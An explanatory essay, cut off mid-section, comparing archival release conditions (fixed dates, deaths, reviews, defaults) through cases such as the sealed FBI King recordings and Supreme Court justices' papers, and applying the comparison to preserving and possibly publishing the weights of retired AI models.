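# Fixed dates or events: release conditions for closed archives and for archived AI models

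## What a release condition is and how it works

Most archives hold some records that the public may not yet see. A release condition is the rule for when such a record opens. It may be a date ("open on 1 January 2041"), an event ("open on the death of the author"), or a reviewer's judgment, after reading the record, that it can no longer do harm. Archivists, governments and donors of private papers have long had to choose between such rules. AI companies now face a similar choice because they withdraw models from service, sometimes within two years of launch, and keep the files needed to run them.

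### Why archives close records

Archivists treat openness as the default and closure as an exception that needs a reason. The International Council on Archives' *Principles of Access to Archives* (2012), which delegates of national archives and professional associations adopted unanimously, lists the usual reasons: privacy, safety, police and other investigations, commercial secrets and national security. Donors can add their own terms in a deed of gift or a will.

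Privacy closures tend to be based on the length of a person's life. The Royal Berkshire Archives in England usually closes records about named adults for 30 to 50 years, and for up to 75 years if the person was under 21. Closures for trade secrets depend on the market instead. The council's *Technical Guidance on Managing Archives with Restrictions* (2014) includes a sample policy under which business information given in confidence can open once its release would no longer cause substantial competitive harm. Closures set by donors are less predictable. At the University of Baltimore, some collections, typically those of lineage societies, are open only to researchers who have the donor's permission. Archivists accept such terms partly because a donor who cannot get them may keep the papers at home or burn them.

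In most of these cases the archive expects the harm from disclosure to fade. An item's sensitivity is the harm that disclosing it at a given time would be expected to cause, and its closure period is the time during which the archive keeps it from the public. A release condition is then a prediction of when the item's sensitivity will have fallen far enough for the archive to release it.

### The parts of a release condition

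No restriction lasts forever, writes Peterson (2024), in *Principles of Access to Archives*, a commentary on the principles by the archivist who chaired the group that drafted them. It ends after a set period, or when an event happens, or when enough time has passed that disclosure will do no harm. These three endings correspond to three kinds of trigger:

- A **time trigger** is a release condition met on a date that anyone can calculate when the archive closes the item.
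- An **event trigger** is met when something happens whose date nobody knows at that point, such as a death or the end of a weapons programme.
- A **review trigger** is met only when an authorised person examines the item and finds it fit to open.

An **availability trigger** is an event trigger that is met when people can get the same information or capability from another source. Archivists already consider this when they review files. The International Council on Archives tells them to check whether a sensitive fact is already lawfully public, for instance because the file contains a transcript from open court. Under an availability trigger, availability elsewhere would be enough by itself to open the item.

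A trigger works as a rule only if people know when the closure period starts, and practice on this varies. The Society of American Archivists' *Conditions Governing Access*, part of its standard for describing collections, gives sample notes that count from the creation of a record, from the latest date in a file and from the day the archive took the papers in. If a letter written in 1970 reached the archive in 2005, a restriction reading "closed for twenty years" could therefore end in 1990 or 2025. The University of Toronto's archival style guide, in its entry on *Restrictions*, sensibly advises archivists to print the calculated end date.

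A person or body, called the certifier, must also declare that the condition has been met. With a time trigger this job is clerical, but with a review trigger the outcome depends almost entirely on how well it is done. Peterson describes a case that had a certifier at every stage but no review. A US government doctor ran experiments in Guatemala in the 1940s, trying to infect soldiers and prisoners with syphilis and gonorrhoea. He took the records with him, gave them to an American university in 1990 and controlled access until he died, when control passed to a dean. When a historian asked to see the papers, the dean allowed complete access, apparently without reading them, and the historian saw the names and photographs of test subjects, some of them still alive.

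The default is what happens to the item, opening or continued closure, if nobody acts. It is easy to leave out. The particulars that the Society of American Archivists suggests for a restriction note include the end date, the authority, a contact for appeals and the authorised users, but not the default. The records of El Salvador's truth commission, which reported in 1993, show the harm that a default of continued closure can do. They went to the United Nations in New York under a closure with no time limit and no procedure for granting access. Peterson points out that an international court has since required El Salvador to account for the massacre at El Mozote, which makes the records important evidence, yet there is still no way to gain access to them. The UN has also read the closure as a ban on preservation work, so the fragile tapes and electronic files are decaying, and little may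 be left by the time the records are opened.

A backstop date limits the damage if no event opens an item. On that date, either the item opens or its keeper must make a new case for keeping it closed. Britain uses the second, weaker form for records that government departments hold back past the normal 20-year point for transfer. According to The National Archives, a department needs a minister's approval, which lasts for a designated period, usually up to ten years.

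### One file under three triggers

Suppose an archive holds a disciplinary file on an engineer at a state laboratory. The engineer was born in 1935 and the last paper in the file dates from 1990. Under a time trigger of fifty years from the last paper, the file opens on 1 January 2041. Under an event trigger, it opens when the engineer dies, in 2018. Under a review trigger, an archivist must read it during 2020 and may open it, keep it closed, or release it with some pages held back.

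Now suppose things go as they often do. The engineer dies abroad and nobody tells the archive. The archive is short of staff and the 2020 review does not take place. Nobody thinks about the file again until a historian asks for it in 2050.

| Trigger | Opens if everyone acts on time | Nobody acts, default is opening | Nobody acts, default is continued closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty years from last paper | 2041 | 2041 | 2050 |
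| Engineer's death | 2018 | 2036 | 2050 |
| Review due in 2020 | 2020, if the reviewer agrees | 2021 | 2050 |

The 2036 entry is based on the archive's presumption that the engineer died by the age of 100. An event trigger needs a backstop like this to open records by default, because they would otherwise stay closed if nobody reported the death. The council's sample policy similarly lets personnel files open once enough time has passed to presume the person dead.

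In the last column, three rules with different triggers all give the same date, which depends only on when somebody asked. An archive that debates dates and events for months but leaves the default unstated has probably spent its effort on the wrong part of the rule.

Opening is not always the better default, because it carries a real risk when the closure period was a guess or the harm would be severe. If the file also holds a page on a colleague's illness, the 2021 opening makes that page public without anyone having read it. The Royal Berkshire Archives do open records at the start of each year once their closure periods have ended, but somebody set a cautious period for those records in advance.

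### Rules that look alike

Some common rules combine an event trigger with a date trigger. French law, for example, keeps medical secrets closed until twenty-five years after the person's death. Nobody can work out the opening date when the archive closes the file, because it depends on when the person dies. Once the archive has recorded the death, it can calculate the date. But the rule shares the weakness of every event trigger, since somebody must first learn that the person has died.

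A rule can also require both an event and an age. One of the American society's sample notes keeps each of a university president's files closed until the president leaves office or the file is more than ten years old, whichever is later. A letter from 2000 becomes available around 2010 if the president left in 2005, but only in 2015 if the president stayed until then.

Review dates cause more confusion, because in a catalogue they can look just like opening dates. The International Council on Archives distinguishes records that an archive will release automatically at the end of a set period from records that it will then review for possible release. A reader who sees "2035" beside a file cannot tell whether the date is a time trigger that will open the file or the year when the archive will decide whether to open it, and may well choose to wait another ten years. United States rules on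 secret documents, which ask officials to choose a date or an event for declassification at the outset, concern automatic release.

A donor's permission is harder to classify. A letter from the donor opening the papers to everyone works as an event trigger, but if the donor approves readers one at a time, the collection never opens, however many people get in. The council discourages terms that require the archive to consult the donor, because they depend on the donor answering letters. It would limit any such terms to a fixed time or a specific event.

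### Retired AI models and their weights

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and a computer uses to calculate each reply. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Companies usually keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send in text and receive answers.

Retiring a model means ending that general service, usually to save money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Storing the weights is much cheaper, and Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. An archived model is one that has been withdrawn from general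 service but whose weights are kept.

Anthropic's undertaking covers only preservation. Anthropic named no date, event or reviewer that would lead it to publish the weights, so they stay closed by default. Unlike an archive that closes a file for a limited time, it never promised to publish them. It did give reasons for wanting old models to be available, including that researchers still have a lot to learn from them.

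The fullest way to open an archived model is an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, note that most models called "open source" are really open-weight, since their developers do not publish the training data or the full training process. They list benefits of releasing the weights, which lets outsiders check a developer's claims and do research on how models work internally that requires direct access to the weights.

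### Opening a file and publishing weights

Both acts are hard to undo, though not equally hard. Archives sometimes withdraw records they have already opened. Under The National Archives' *Reclosure Policy*, a panel can withdraw an open file after someone reports sensitive information in it. The Ministry of Defence's *Review of nuclear archive records update* (2024) concerns a large-scale withdrawal of nuclear-related files. By October 2025 the ministry had returned about 66,000 of them to public access and was still working through several thousand more. Historians resent the practice. McClean, in *Access under review*, objects that thousands of once-open documents have been withdrawn since 2012, and the International Council on Archives does not support closing records that were already public.

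Reclosure can work, up to a point, because the original is kept in one building and perhaps a handful of people have read it. Reclosure does not affect copies they have made, and the National Archives can only remind anyone who holds one that data protection law governs its use.

Even this partial remedy is missing for model weights. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot close a published one. The developer also can no longer decide who uses the model, watch for misuse, or replace a faulty version everywhere at once. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, likewise treats release as irreversible and adds that users can bypass a model's built-in safeguards by training it further.

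The bigger difference is that someone who reads an opened file learns something, while someone who downloads a model's weights can use them to do something, repeatedly and without understanding how it works. Some files, such as weapon designs, also help people act, but the reader must still supply the skill and labour, whereas a capable model supplies some of both. However, Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt, so the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

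Archivists can also black out a few sensitive sentences in a file and release the rest. The nearest equivalent for a model would be to make it "unlearn" a dangerous skill before publication, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists reliable unlearning methods among the things researchers have yet to develop. For now, developers who publish a model's weights must assume that they are releasing its dangerous skills along with its useful ones.

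### Supervised access

Supervised access lets approved people use a closed item on stated terms while it stays closed to everyone else. The International Council on Archives' 2011 draft of the *Principles* included a sample agreement for this, in which the researcher promises to publish nothing without the director's permission and to return or destroy any copies when the work is done.

The council's 2014 guidance describes such agreements as "not a preferred practice" because they substantially raise the risk of unauthorised disclosure, especially when researchers take copies away. Peterson objects on grounds of fairness to archives that admit only "bona fide" researchers without defining the term, since staff can then apply it as they please.

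Supervision may be easier for models in one respect, because the company can keep the weights while others use the model. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to outside programmers. This is far looser than a reading room with approved readers, but users take away only the model's answers. Anthropic can also end their access at any time, whereas an archive has no such control over what a reader remembers.

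Answers alone won't serve every kind of research, though. Someone studying a model's internal workings needs the weights, and unless the developer publishes them, that probably means working on the developer's machines under its supervision. The developer then decides who gets access, and Peterson's complaint about undefined "bona fide" researchers would apply there too.

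## Opening on a fixed date

A time trigger is the simplest release condition to write and to run. The argument for it is that anyone can calculate the date, nobody has to certify that a condition has been met, opening requires no new decision, and researchers can plan. These four claims are all roughly true, but less so than they seem.

### The case for a date

Anyone who knows the rule and the starting date can work out, without asking the archive, when a file will open. This is harder for a document that draws on other documents. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), the basis of the current US rules on secret documents, requires officials who summarise several secret papers to give the summary the longest closure period among them. If one paper opens in 2030 and another in 2045, the summary stays secret until 2045. A reader who cannot see the sources cannot check that date. If one of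 the sources opens on an event, such as the end of an operation, even the official may not know which period is the longest.

With a fixed date, nobody has to establish that a person has died or that a danger has passed. But somebody usually has the power to move the date, and that person can matter as much as someone certifying a condition would. Somebody also has to carry out the opening. US presidents since Truman have issued orders with declassification provisions, but the orders before 1995 opened few records. David explains in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (2007) that they were essentially voluntary, had many exceptions or took effect unevenly. He adds that even when an agency does declassify a paper, major problems hamper the public's access to it.

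Opening records on a fixed date saves staff time. Under an order that President Carter signed in 1978, US agencies had to review their older secret records. Between 1980 and 1982, by David's account, they reviewed over 140 million pages and declassified over 100 million of them. A fixed date would have opened those 100 million pages without anyone reading them, but it would also have opened the other 40 million or so, which the reviewers did not clear. The reviewers were probably too cautious about some of those pages, but with a fixed date nobody checks which ones are still sensitive. The archivist or official instead chooses the opening date on the day the records are closed, when they know least about how the sensitivity will change.

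Perhaps the best of the four arguments for a fixed date is that it lets people plan. A historian who knows that a collection opens in 2031 can apply for a grant in 2029 and interview elderly witnesses in the meantime. People named in the files, or their children, can also prepare. These plans depend on the date not moving, so a published date is less useful if officials can extend the closure period up until its last day.

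### The US rule for secret documents

The United States has tried several fixed periods for declassification. According to David, Kennedy's 1961 order declassified ordinary secrets after twelve years, Nixon's 1972 order after at most ten, and Carter's after six. But the exceptions were wide. Kennedy's order exempted information from foreign governments, intelligence material and anything that officials thought needed protection indefinitely, while Carter's let agency heads and officials with Top Secret authority set periods of up to twenty years. In 1982 Reagan abandoned the fixed periods and asked officials to name a date or event only when they could determine one.

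Agencies then declassified fewer pages in fourteen years than they had in the last three years under Carter. The pages opened under Carter came out of the compulsory reviews, and Reagan dropped that requirement for every agency except the National Archives. The drop in output is therefore better evidence of the effect of reviews than of the effect of fixed periods.

The current rule is section 2001.12 in title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the collection of US agency rules. Under the text in eCFR's *Duration of classification*, current to August 2026, an official who makes new information secret must go through a sequence:

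1. The official first tries to find a date or event less than 10 years away that coincides with the lapse of the information's sensitivity. The plan for a naval exercise might open when the exercise ends.
2. An official who cannot find one ordinarily sets a date 10 years after the decision. This might happen with a negotiating position in a dispute that has no obvious end.
3. If 10 years will not do, the official sets a later date, at most 25 years after the decision. The design of a radar that the navy expects to use for two decades could fall here.

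The last step in the regulation is oddly worded. It applies when the official is "unable to determine a date or event of 10 years", but an official can always work out the date ten years from now. Obama's order is clearer because it reserves the longer period for information whose sensitivity requires it.

The order puts a date or event suited to the information first, and the official uses a round number of years only when they don't know of one. It is therefore a mixed rule, in which an event trigger can take precedence over a time trigger. Neither a date nor an event may extend secrecy beyond the period allowed, so the plan could not stay secret forever just because the navy kept postponing its exercise. Earlier orders had permitted open-ended markings such as "Originating Agency's Determination Required", but Obama's states that no information may remain classified indefinitely.

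Officials may not look hard for a fitted date. The order requires them to mark each document with a concise reason for making it secret, but the markings it lists don't include a reason for how long it should stay secret. An official in a hurry can write "10 years", and nothing on the page will show whether a better date was available.

The sequence does not apply to information whose disclosure would clearly reveal a human intelligence source or the key design concepts of a weapon of mass destruction. The period for that information can be up to 75 years.

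If the official with authority over the information does nothing, it loses its secret status when the date or event arrives. Before then, the official may extend the period to no more than 25 years from the record's origin if the information still meets the standards for secrecy, and must make reasonable attempts to tell everyone known to hold it. The original period runs from the decision to classify, so the two limits can start on different days. Making the information secret again after it has lost that status is harder, because the order requires a decision on each document, under the direction of the agency's head, the deputy head or another senior official. If the public has already received the document, the head must approve personally in writing, and officials must be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it.

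The rule requires someone to act to prevent the opening and makes the consequences of acting late worse, but it does not guarantee that the opening will happen on the set date.

### Why one period suits so few files

A simple model shows how much a fitted date can matter. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from measurements of real files. Suppose that a file's sensitivity halves every *h* years. If it starts at S₀, then after *t* years it is

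S(t) = S₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose also that a file is fit to open once its sensitivity has fallen to 1/64 of its starting value, or about 1.6%. This takes six halvings, or 6*h* years. The table gives the results for a flat closure period of 25 years.

| Sensitivity halves every | Fit to open after | Sensitivity left at 25 years | Effect of a 25-year period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 years | 0.02% | Closed 13 years too long |
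| 4 years | 24 years | 1.3% | Closed 1 year too long |
| 10 years | 60 years | 18% | Opens 35 years too early |

The flat period works for the middle file only because 25 happens to be close to six times four. When the slowest file opens, it is still about eleven times as sensitive as the threshold allows.

Lengthening the period to sixty years for every file would protect the one that takes longest to become ready for release, but it would keep the fastest closed for 48 years after it was ready. Still, a cautious archivist with a mixed collection might choose sixty years, because opening a file is hard to undo. This may be one reason flat periods tend to be long.

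Under the US rule, an official who knew that the first file would be ready to open in 12 years could set that date at the third step. Under the standard 10-year period, the file would open at one thirty-second of its starting value, twice the threshold. The 60-year file could stay closed long enough only if it concerned a human source or a weapon of mass destruction, because the ordinary sequence does not allow a date that late.

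Officials do not know *h*, and each year of error in their guess moves the opening date by six years. A guess of 7 produces a closure period of 42 years. If the true half-life is 10, that is 18 years too short, but better than the flat 25. If the true half-life is 4, it is 18 years too long, and the flat period would have been much better. A fitted date is worth setting only when the person who sets it knows something about the particular file.

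Sensitivity also may not decay smoothly. The naval plan might stay highly sensitive until the exercise ends, then lose almost all of its sensitivity within a day. A half-life can't describe that drop, and a date chosen in advance fits only if the exercise runs on schedule. This is presumably why the first step of the US rule allows an event as well as a date.

### The King recordings

A date is of little use if people who dislike it can easily change it. A dispute over the FBI's recordings of Martin Luther King tested this in 2025. Between 1963 and 1968 the bureau tapped telephones and hid microphones in King's home, in hotel rooms and in the offices of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the civil rights organisation he led. In 1976 the conference and King's assistant, Bernard Lee, sued the FBI's director and several agents for damages and asked the court to have the files destroyed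 or locked away.

According to the Southern Christian Leadership Conference's *Plaintiffs’ Response in Opposition to the United States’ Motion to Unseal Tapes* (2025), the court dismissed the damages claims on 31 January 1977 because they had come too late. It also ordered the FBI to gather all known copies of the tapes, transcripts and logs and deliver them to the National Archives, which was to keep them under seal for fifty years.

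The seal immediately affected more than the tapes. *Lesar v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* began in April 1977 as a suit for the release of government documents about King. According to the judgment, the department had concluded that the seal also barred it from releasing the volumes of a task force report that summarised the surveillance.

Sources disagree even on the end date, by almost nine months. News-Press NOW gives 31 January 2027, fifty years after the order. But the FBI twice asked for more time and made its last delivery on 26 October 1977. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference counts the fifty years from that delivery, which gives 26 October 2027.

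On 23 January 2025 President Trump ordered the release of records about King's assassination. Government lawyers then asked the court to lift the seal early so that the Attorney General could search the files for anything about the assassination. They argued that the public had waited long enough and that fifty years was at the high end of sealing periods for sensitive documents.

The conference answered that a president has no power to override a court's seal. It doubted that the files had much to do with the assassination, since the FBI began investigating the murder only on the evening King died, and the surveillance files stop in 1968. The recordings also very likely included conversations between the conference's officers and their lawyers, which the law protects forever. The conference also pointed to the government's release of the Kennedy assassination files a few weeks earlier, which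 had exposed the Social Security numbers and other personal details of hundreds of people.

King's surviving children also opposed the request. Bernice King hoped the files would remain permanently sealed or be destroyed. On her view, as on the argument from legal privilege, the recordings would never become fit to open. The government thought fifty years was too long, so the period matched neither its view of the harm nor hers.

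The court refused the request on 18 November 2025, according to New Journal and Guide's *SCLC Victory*. Amsterdam News (2025) reports that Judge Richard Leon thought the seal that the parties had agreed to in the 1970s should continue, and that public curiosity did not outweigh the King family's privacy. Both newspapers relied on a statement from the winning side, so the judge's own reasoning may have been narrower.

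The date stayed in place even though a president wanted it moved, because a court had set it and the government had to persuade that court to change it. An official who sets a date for an ordinary secret document can extend it without asking anyone outside the agency. The case tested only an attempt to open early. Postponement is the more familiar problem, as with the Kennedy assassination records that stayed partly closed after their 2017 deadline. The King seal has not yet reached the point where anyone could ask for more time.

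In July 2025 the government published 243,496 pages of records on Martin Luther King Jr. WHYY's *Trump administration releases FBI records on Martin Luther King Jr* described scholars and journalists who had been preparing to study the records, which it said were originally sealed until 2027. The article confused the released files with the surveillance recordings, which are the material sealed until 2027. The National Archives' *Records Related to the Assassination of the Reverend Dr. Martin Luther King* (2025) lists the FBI's files on the murder investigation and records from the CIA and State Department, but not the recordings. The researcher Stuart Wexler was still correcting the mistake at a congressional hearing in January 2026, as the Task Force on the Declassification of Federal Secrets' *Hearing Wrap Up* reports.

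The chair of that hearing, Anna Paulina Luna, assumed otherwise. In *Luna Opens Hearing on Declassified MLK Records*, she said a 1977 settlement requires the FBI to release its records in 2027. But the sentence in the court's order that sets the fifty years only requires the Archivist to keep the files sealed for that period, not to publish them afterward. According to King's son Martin Luther King III, nobody has ever reviewed the files to protect the privacy of the people recorded. The National Archives warned readers of the 2025 release that it might withhold some information as freedom-of-information law requires, and it could do the same with the recordings. In that case, a review will begin in 2027, and the public may have to wait longer to hear them.

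## Opening after a person's death

Many fixed closure periods are guesses about when people will have died. The United States keeps individual census answers closed for 72 years, a figure that matched life expectancy when officials chose it, according to the Society of American Archivists' policy statement *Confidentiality of Private Information Held in Records* (2017). Donors of private papers have often reasoned the same way. In *The Origins of Restrictions on Access to Personal Papers*, Geselbracht (1986) lists fixed periods of 25, 50 or even 100 years as one of the two most popular donor restrictions. He suggests that donors felt safest shutting everyone out until their whole generation had left active life.

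A death trigger ties the opening to the person's actual death instead of a guess about when it will occur. It is probably the most common event trigger. Death works well as a trigger because it ends or weakens the interest that the closure protects, governments record it publicly, and the archive can't control when it happens.

### What a death changes

The archivists' society wants US law to state that the right to privacy generally ends with death. It makes an exception for parents, spouses and children, who have their own privacy interests. A dead man's medical file may reveal a genetic condition that his daughter has inherited, and his family may want a say over photographs of his body. Legislators often protect relatives by keeping records closed for some years after the death.

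A family may want papers kept closed for decades after a death. In *Not So Public*, Sax describes how President Warren Harding's descendants kept his love letters to Carrie Phillips closed until 2014, 91 years after he died. In 1951 the psychoanalyst Kurt Eissler deposited Sigmund Freud's papers at the Library of Congress and sealed one item until 2113, 174 years after Freud's death. Sax thinks no ordinary concern for privacy could justify this. Eissler wanted to protect Freud's reputation and argued that Freud could no longer defend himself. On that view, disclosure is worse after death, so an archive that agrees to protect a person's reputation should not expect the person's death to determine when the papers open.

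Finding a person's death in a public register can be difficult. France opens its death registers immediately, but a reader still needs to know which town's register to check, and people emigrate, marry and change their names. A file that lists 400 patients could require 400 searches, some of them abroad.

The archive doesn't control when the person dies, which is an advantage because nobody can accuse it of choosing a convenient date. But it still controls what happens after the death. Harvard's law library holds the papers of Antonin Scalia, a Supreme Court justice who died in 2016, and keeps his case files closed while other judges who took part are alive. In Harvard Law Today's *A window into the world of Justice Scalia*, a member of staff said that about half the files from his earlier years on an appeals court had become eligible for release, but that the library still had to review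 them before they could open.

### When nobody knows the date of death

When the date of death is unknown, lawmakers substitute another date. French records protected by medical secrecy usually open 25 years after the person's death, but if that date is unknown, they open 120 years after birth, as Ouzoulias (2021) set out for the French Senate in *Projet de loi relatif à la prévention d'actes de terrorisme*.

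According to the Bundesarchiv, Germany's Federal Archives Act lets readers use a file about a person without that person's consent once 10 years have passed since the death. If the archive cannot establish the year of death, or could do so only with unreasonable time and effort, the file opens 100 years after the person's birth. If the birth date is just as hard to find, the file opens 60 years after its creation. The limit on effort is useful because archivists can stop searching when a date is too hard to find.

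Scholz (2017) gives the same sequence for the state of Berlin, except that the last step takes 70 years. Austria's rule governs the publication of personal data and allows it 10 years after death or 110 years after birth. JUSLINE's *§ 11 BarchG Veröffentlichung von Werken* reproduces the rule as it stood in 2018.

Subtracting the delay after death from the delay after birth gives the age at which each law in effect presumes that people die:

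| Rule | Death date known | Only birth date known | Neither known | Presumed age at death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, medical secrets | 25 years after death | 120 years after birth | – | 95 |
| Germany, federal files on people | 10 years after death | 100 years after birth | 60 years after creation | 90 |
| Berlin, files on people | 10 years after death | 100 years after birth | 70 years after creation | 90 |
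| Austria, publication of personal data | 10 years after death | 110 years after birth | – | 100 |

If an archive has lost track of someone, their file could therefore open while they are still alive, at age 101 for a German and 120 for a French patient.

The last German step is riskier. If a file about a ten-year-old gives no birth date, it opens 60 years after it was created, when the child would be only 70. For anyone under 40 when the file was created, this is sooner than the 100th anniversary of their birth, so the missing birth date makes the file open earlier. Berlin's 70 years reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and an archivist would do better to estimate the child's birth year from the file.

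The FBI presumes that a person is alive until 100 years after birth, and courts have accepted this. The Society of American Archivists recommends a presumed date of death 100 years after the date on the record, and describes this as consistent with the FBI's rule. The society's date is later than the FBI's by the person's age when the record was made. Counting from the record protects a ten-year-old for life, but a file about a 40-year-old could stay closed until that person would have been 140. The society calls its figure a maximum and encourages shorter periods.

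Some archives use a fixed date instead of checking whether a person has died. The University of Southern Maine (2024) states that privacy ends with death, yet it restricts private data for 100 years from the person's birth or the item's creation. Staff can write the release date on a folder once and don't need to review it later.

Every release condition that depends on an event, such as a person's death, also needs a substitute date. The archive should count that date from something already in the file. Otherwise it will have to search for the starting point instead of for evidence of the death.

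### The longer period or the shorter one

When a rule names both a death and a number of years, it must say which governs. Colgate University's *Restricted Records Policy* closes employee records for 75 years or until the employee's death, whichever is longer. Take a record from 2000 and count the 75 years from its creation, as the university does for its administrative records:

| Employee's death | Whichever is longer | Whichever is shorter |
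|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2075 | 2030 |
| 2080 | 2080 | 2075 |
| Archive never learns of it | No date | 2075 |

Colgate's rule keeps a file closed for 75 years or until the person's death, whichever is later. The death affects the opening date only for someone who outlives the 75 years, such as a clerk hired at 20 who is still alive at 96. For nearly everyone else, the rule works as a time trigger. But when the 75 years end, the archive must still establish that the person has died, and the policy gives no substitute date if it can't. If files opened at the earlier of the two dates, they would open after 75 years at the latest, even if nobody reported the death.

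Colgate closes student records for "75 years or until the death of the record's subject" but does not say which applies. If a record dates from 2000 and the student dies in 2030, it could open then or 45 years later, in 2075.

Germany also uses the longer period. The Act, as given in Pawelletz (2024), *Nutzung von Archivgut des Bundes*, keeps a file on a person closed until both the general closure period, which starts when the record is created, and the ten years after death have ended. A file on someone who died the day after an official wrote it therefore stays closed for the full general period, which makes sense if the file also contains official business.

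It is possible to combine the two forms. William Brennan, who sat on the US Supreme Court until 1990, closed his case files until three years after his own death or until the death of the last justice involved in the case, whichever came later, but for no more than fifteen years after his own death. If *B* is the year Brennan died and *L* the year the last of those justices died, the opening year is

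min(max(*B* + 3, *L*), *B* + 15)

Brennan died in 1997, so no file under this rule could open before 2000 or stay closed past 2012, however long his colleagues lived. His restrictions are complicated, as deMaine (2018) says in *Access to the Justices' Papers*, but they protect his colleagues for a while and still give researchers a latest opening date.

### Waiting for the last colleague

Supreme Court justices treat their drafts, memos and notes of votes as personal property, and no law governs when the public may see them. Each justice sets their own terms, so several collections cover the same cases under different release conditions.

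Thurgood Marshall's terms were among the loosest. His deed of gift closed his papers during his lifetime and then left access to the discretion of the Library of Congress. He died in January 1993, and by May the *Washington Post* was publishing accounts of the court's debates, some of them only two years old. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a majority of the court was "surprised and disappointed". Marshall's family wanted the papers closed again, while the library defended its reading of his instructions, which he could no longer clarify.

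The justice's death had not removed his colleagues' interest in keeping their discussions private. It is less clear whether the early opening of his papers harmed them. deMaine argues that the papers contained nothing scandalous, and that the papers of another justice, Harry Blackmun, show no discernible change in how the justices behaved after 1993. But she also observes that justices who were serving then have since set stricter terms for their own papers, so researchers may have lost more than they gained from the early opening.

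The table combines deMaine's appendix with current details from Vladeck's *The Justices' Papers* (September 2026) to show how much the release conditions now differ. A term is the court's working year, which begins in October.

| Justice | Left the court | What the case files wait for | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall | 1991 | His death, then the library's decision | 1993 |
| Blackmun | 1994 | Five years after his death | 2004 |
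| White | 1993 | Ten years after his death | 2012 |
| Stewart | 1981 | Retirement of every colleague | 2010 |
| Stevens | 2010 | Fixed dates | In stages, 2020 to 2030 |
| Burger | 1986 | Ten years after the last colleague's death, or 2026 if later | 1 December 2033 |
| O'Connor | 2006 | Retirement of colleagues | Open to the 1990 term |
| Rehnquist | 2005 | Deaths of colleagues, in stages | Open to the 1986 term |
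| Scalia | 2016 | Death of everyone else who served that term | Unknown |
| Ginsburg | 2020 | Death of everyone who took part in the case | Unknown |
| Souter | 2009 | Fifty years after his death | 8 May 2075 |

The expected opening date of the Burger papers kept moving later. Duke Law (2016) gave the year as 2026, ignoring the other half of the condition. A notice in William & Mary Libraries' *Warren E. Burger Collection* gave "at least 2028", and a later one gave 2031. The opening remained at least ten years away as long as Sandra Day O'Connor, the last surviving justice who had served with Burger, was alive. William & Mary Libraries could set an exact date only after she died in December 2023.

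If records open only after several people have all died, the opening date depends on whoever lives longest. If each of a justice's eight colleagues independently has a 90% chance of dying within thirty years of a case, the chance that all eight have died by then is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Elena Kagan, born in 1960, was the youngest justice to serve with Scalia, and Vladeck expects Scalia's case files to stay closed for probably at least another 30 years.

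Opening an archive in stages makes some files available sooner. The Hoover Institution has released 105 boxes of Rehnquist's files on cases from October 1981 to October 1985, the years after O'Connor joined the court. Those boxes would still be closed if Rehnquist had kept everything closed until his last colleague died.

Waiting for colleagues to die, rather than retire, can also keep files closed longer. O'Connor's files for the 1987 to 1990 terms are open because every justice from those years has left the court. Rehnquist's files for the same terms are closed, presumably because Anthony Kennedy, who retired in 2018, is still alive. A memo that Rehnquist sent to all his colleagues may well be available in O'Connor's files in Washington while his own copy remains closed in California.

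The justices seem to have understood that they need common terms for closing their papers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How the Supreme Court locks away its own history* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Scalia left no instructions for his papers, and that Chief Justice John Roberts then led private talks about sealing the justices' papers more uniformly. People who knew of the talks remembered a consensus but disagreed about its terms. John Paul Stevens, who had retired by then, had already chosen fixed dates, and his files up to the 2004 term opened while Clarence Thomas was still on the court.

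Retirement is a better trigger than death if the aim is to let sitting justices argue freely. deMaine prefers retirement, followed by a closure period of ten to twenty years, because it makes the timetable more predictable. But a colleague can delay the release by choosing when to retire, which nobody can do under a rule based on death. O'Connor's files for 1991 to 2004, for example, remain closed for as long as Thomas stays on the court.

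### When one death is enough

A person's death is a good proxy for the end of harm when nearly all the harm from opening a record would have fallen on that person. This may be true of a bank statement or a disciplinary file about an employee's drinking. The archive must also be able to learn of the death or have a sensible substitute date.

Opening papers when one person dies works badly if the papers record a relationship. Suppose a retired smuggler gives a university an interview on the promise that it will stay closed until he dies, and he names two partners. After his death nobody can prosecute him, but his partners can still go to prison, and they never agreed to the terms. The promise protects only the speaker, although the interview may be most dangerous to the people he talks about.

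An archive that receives such an interview could withhold the names, or wait until the partners have died as well. If it waits, it needs to set a latest date for opening. Sax suggests limiting closure to the lifetimes of those directly affected, or to roughly two generations, which he puts at about 40 years. He accepts that this will sometimes hurt more distant heirs, but thinks it would almost certainly avoid the most painful injuries. Brennan's stricter limit of fifteen years is probably too short to protect the smuggler's partners if they were young when he died.

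Some records stay closed because a reader could do something dangerous with them, so a person's death does not affect their release. Under French law, documents that would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction are closed permanently, even after the engineer who wrote them dies.

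## Opening when a programme ends or a technique falls out of use

The plans of a fort are most useful to an enemy while soldiers occupy it, and a description of how spies pass messages is most useful while they still use the method. An archive can keep such records closed until the fort or method goes out of use, much as it keeps a file about a person closed until that person dies. In 2021 France passed a law that applies this condition to some of its most sensitive defence records.

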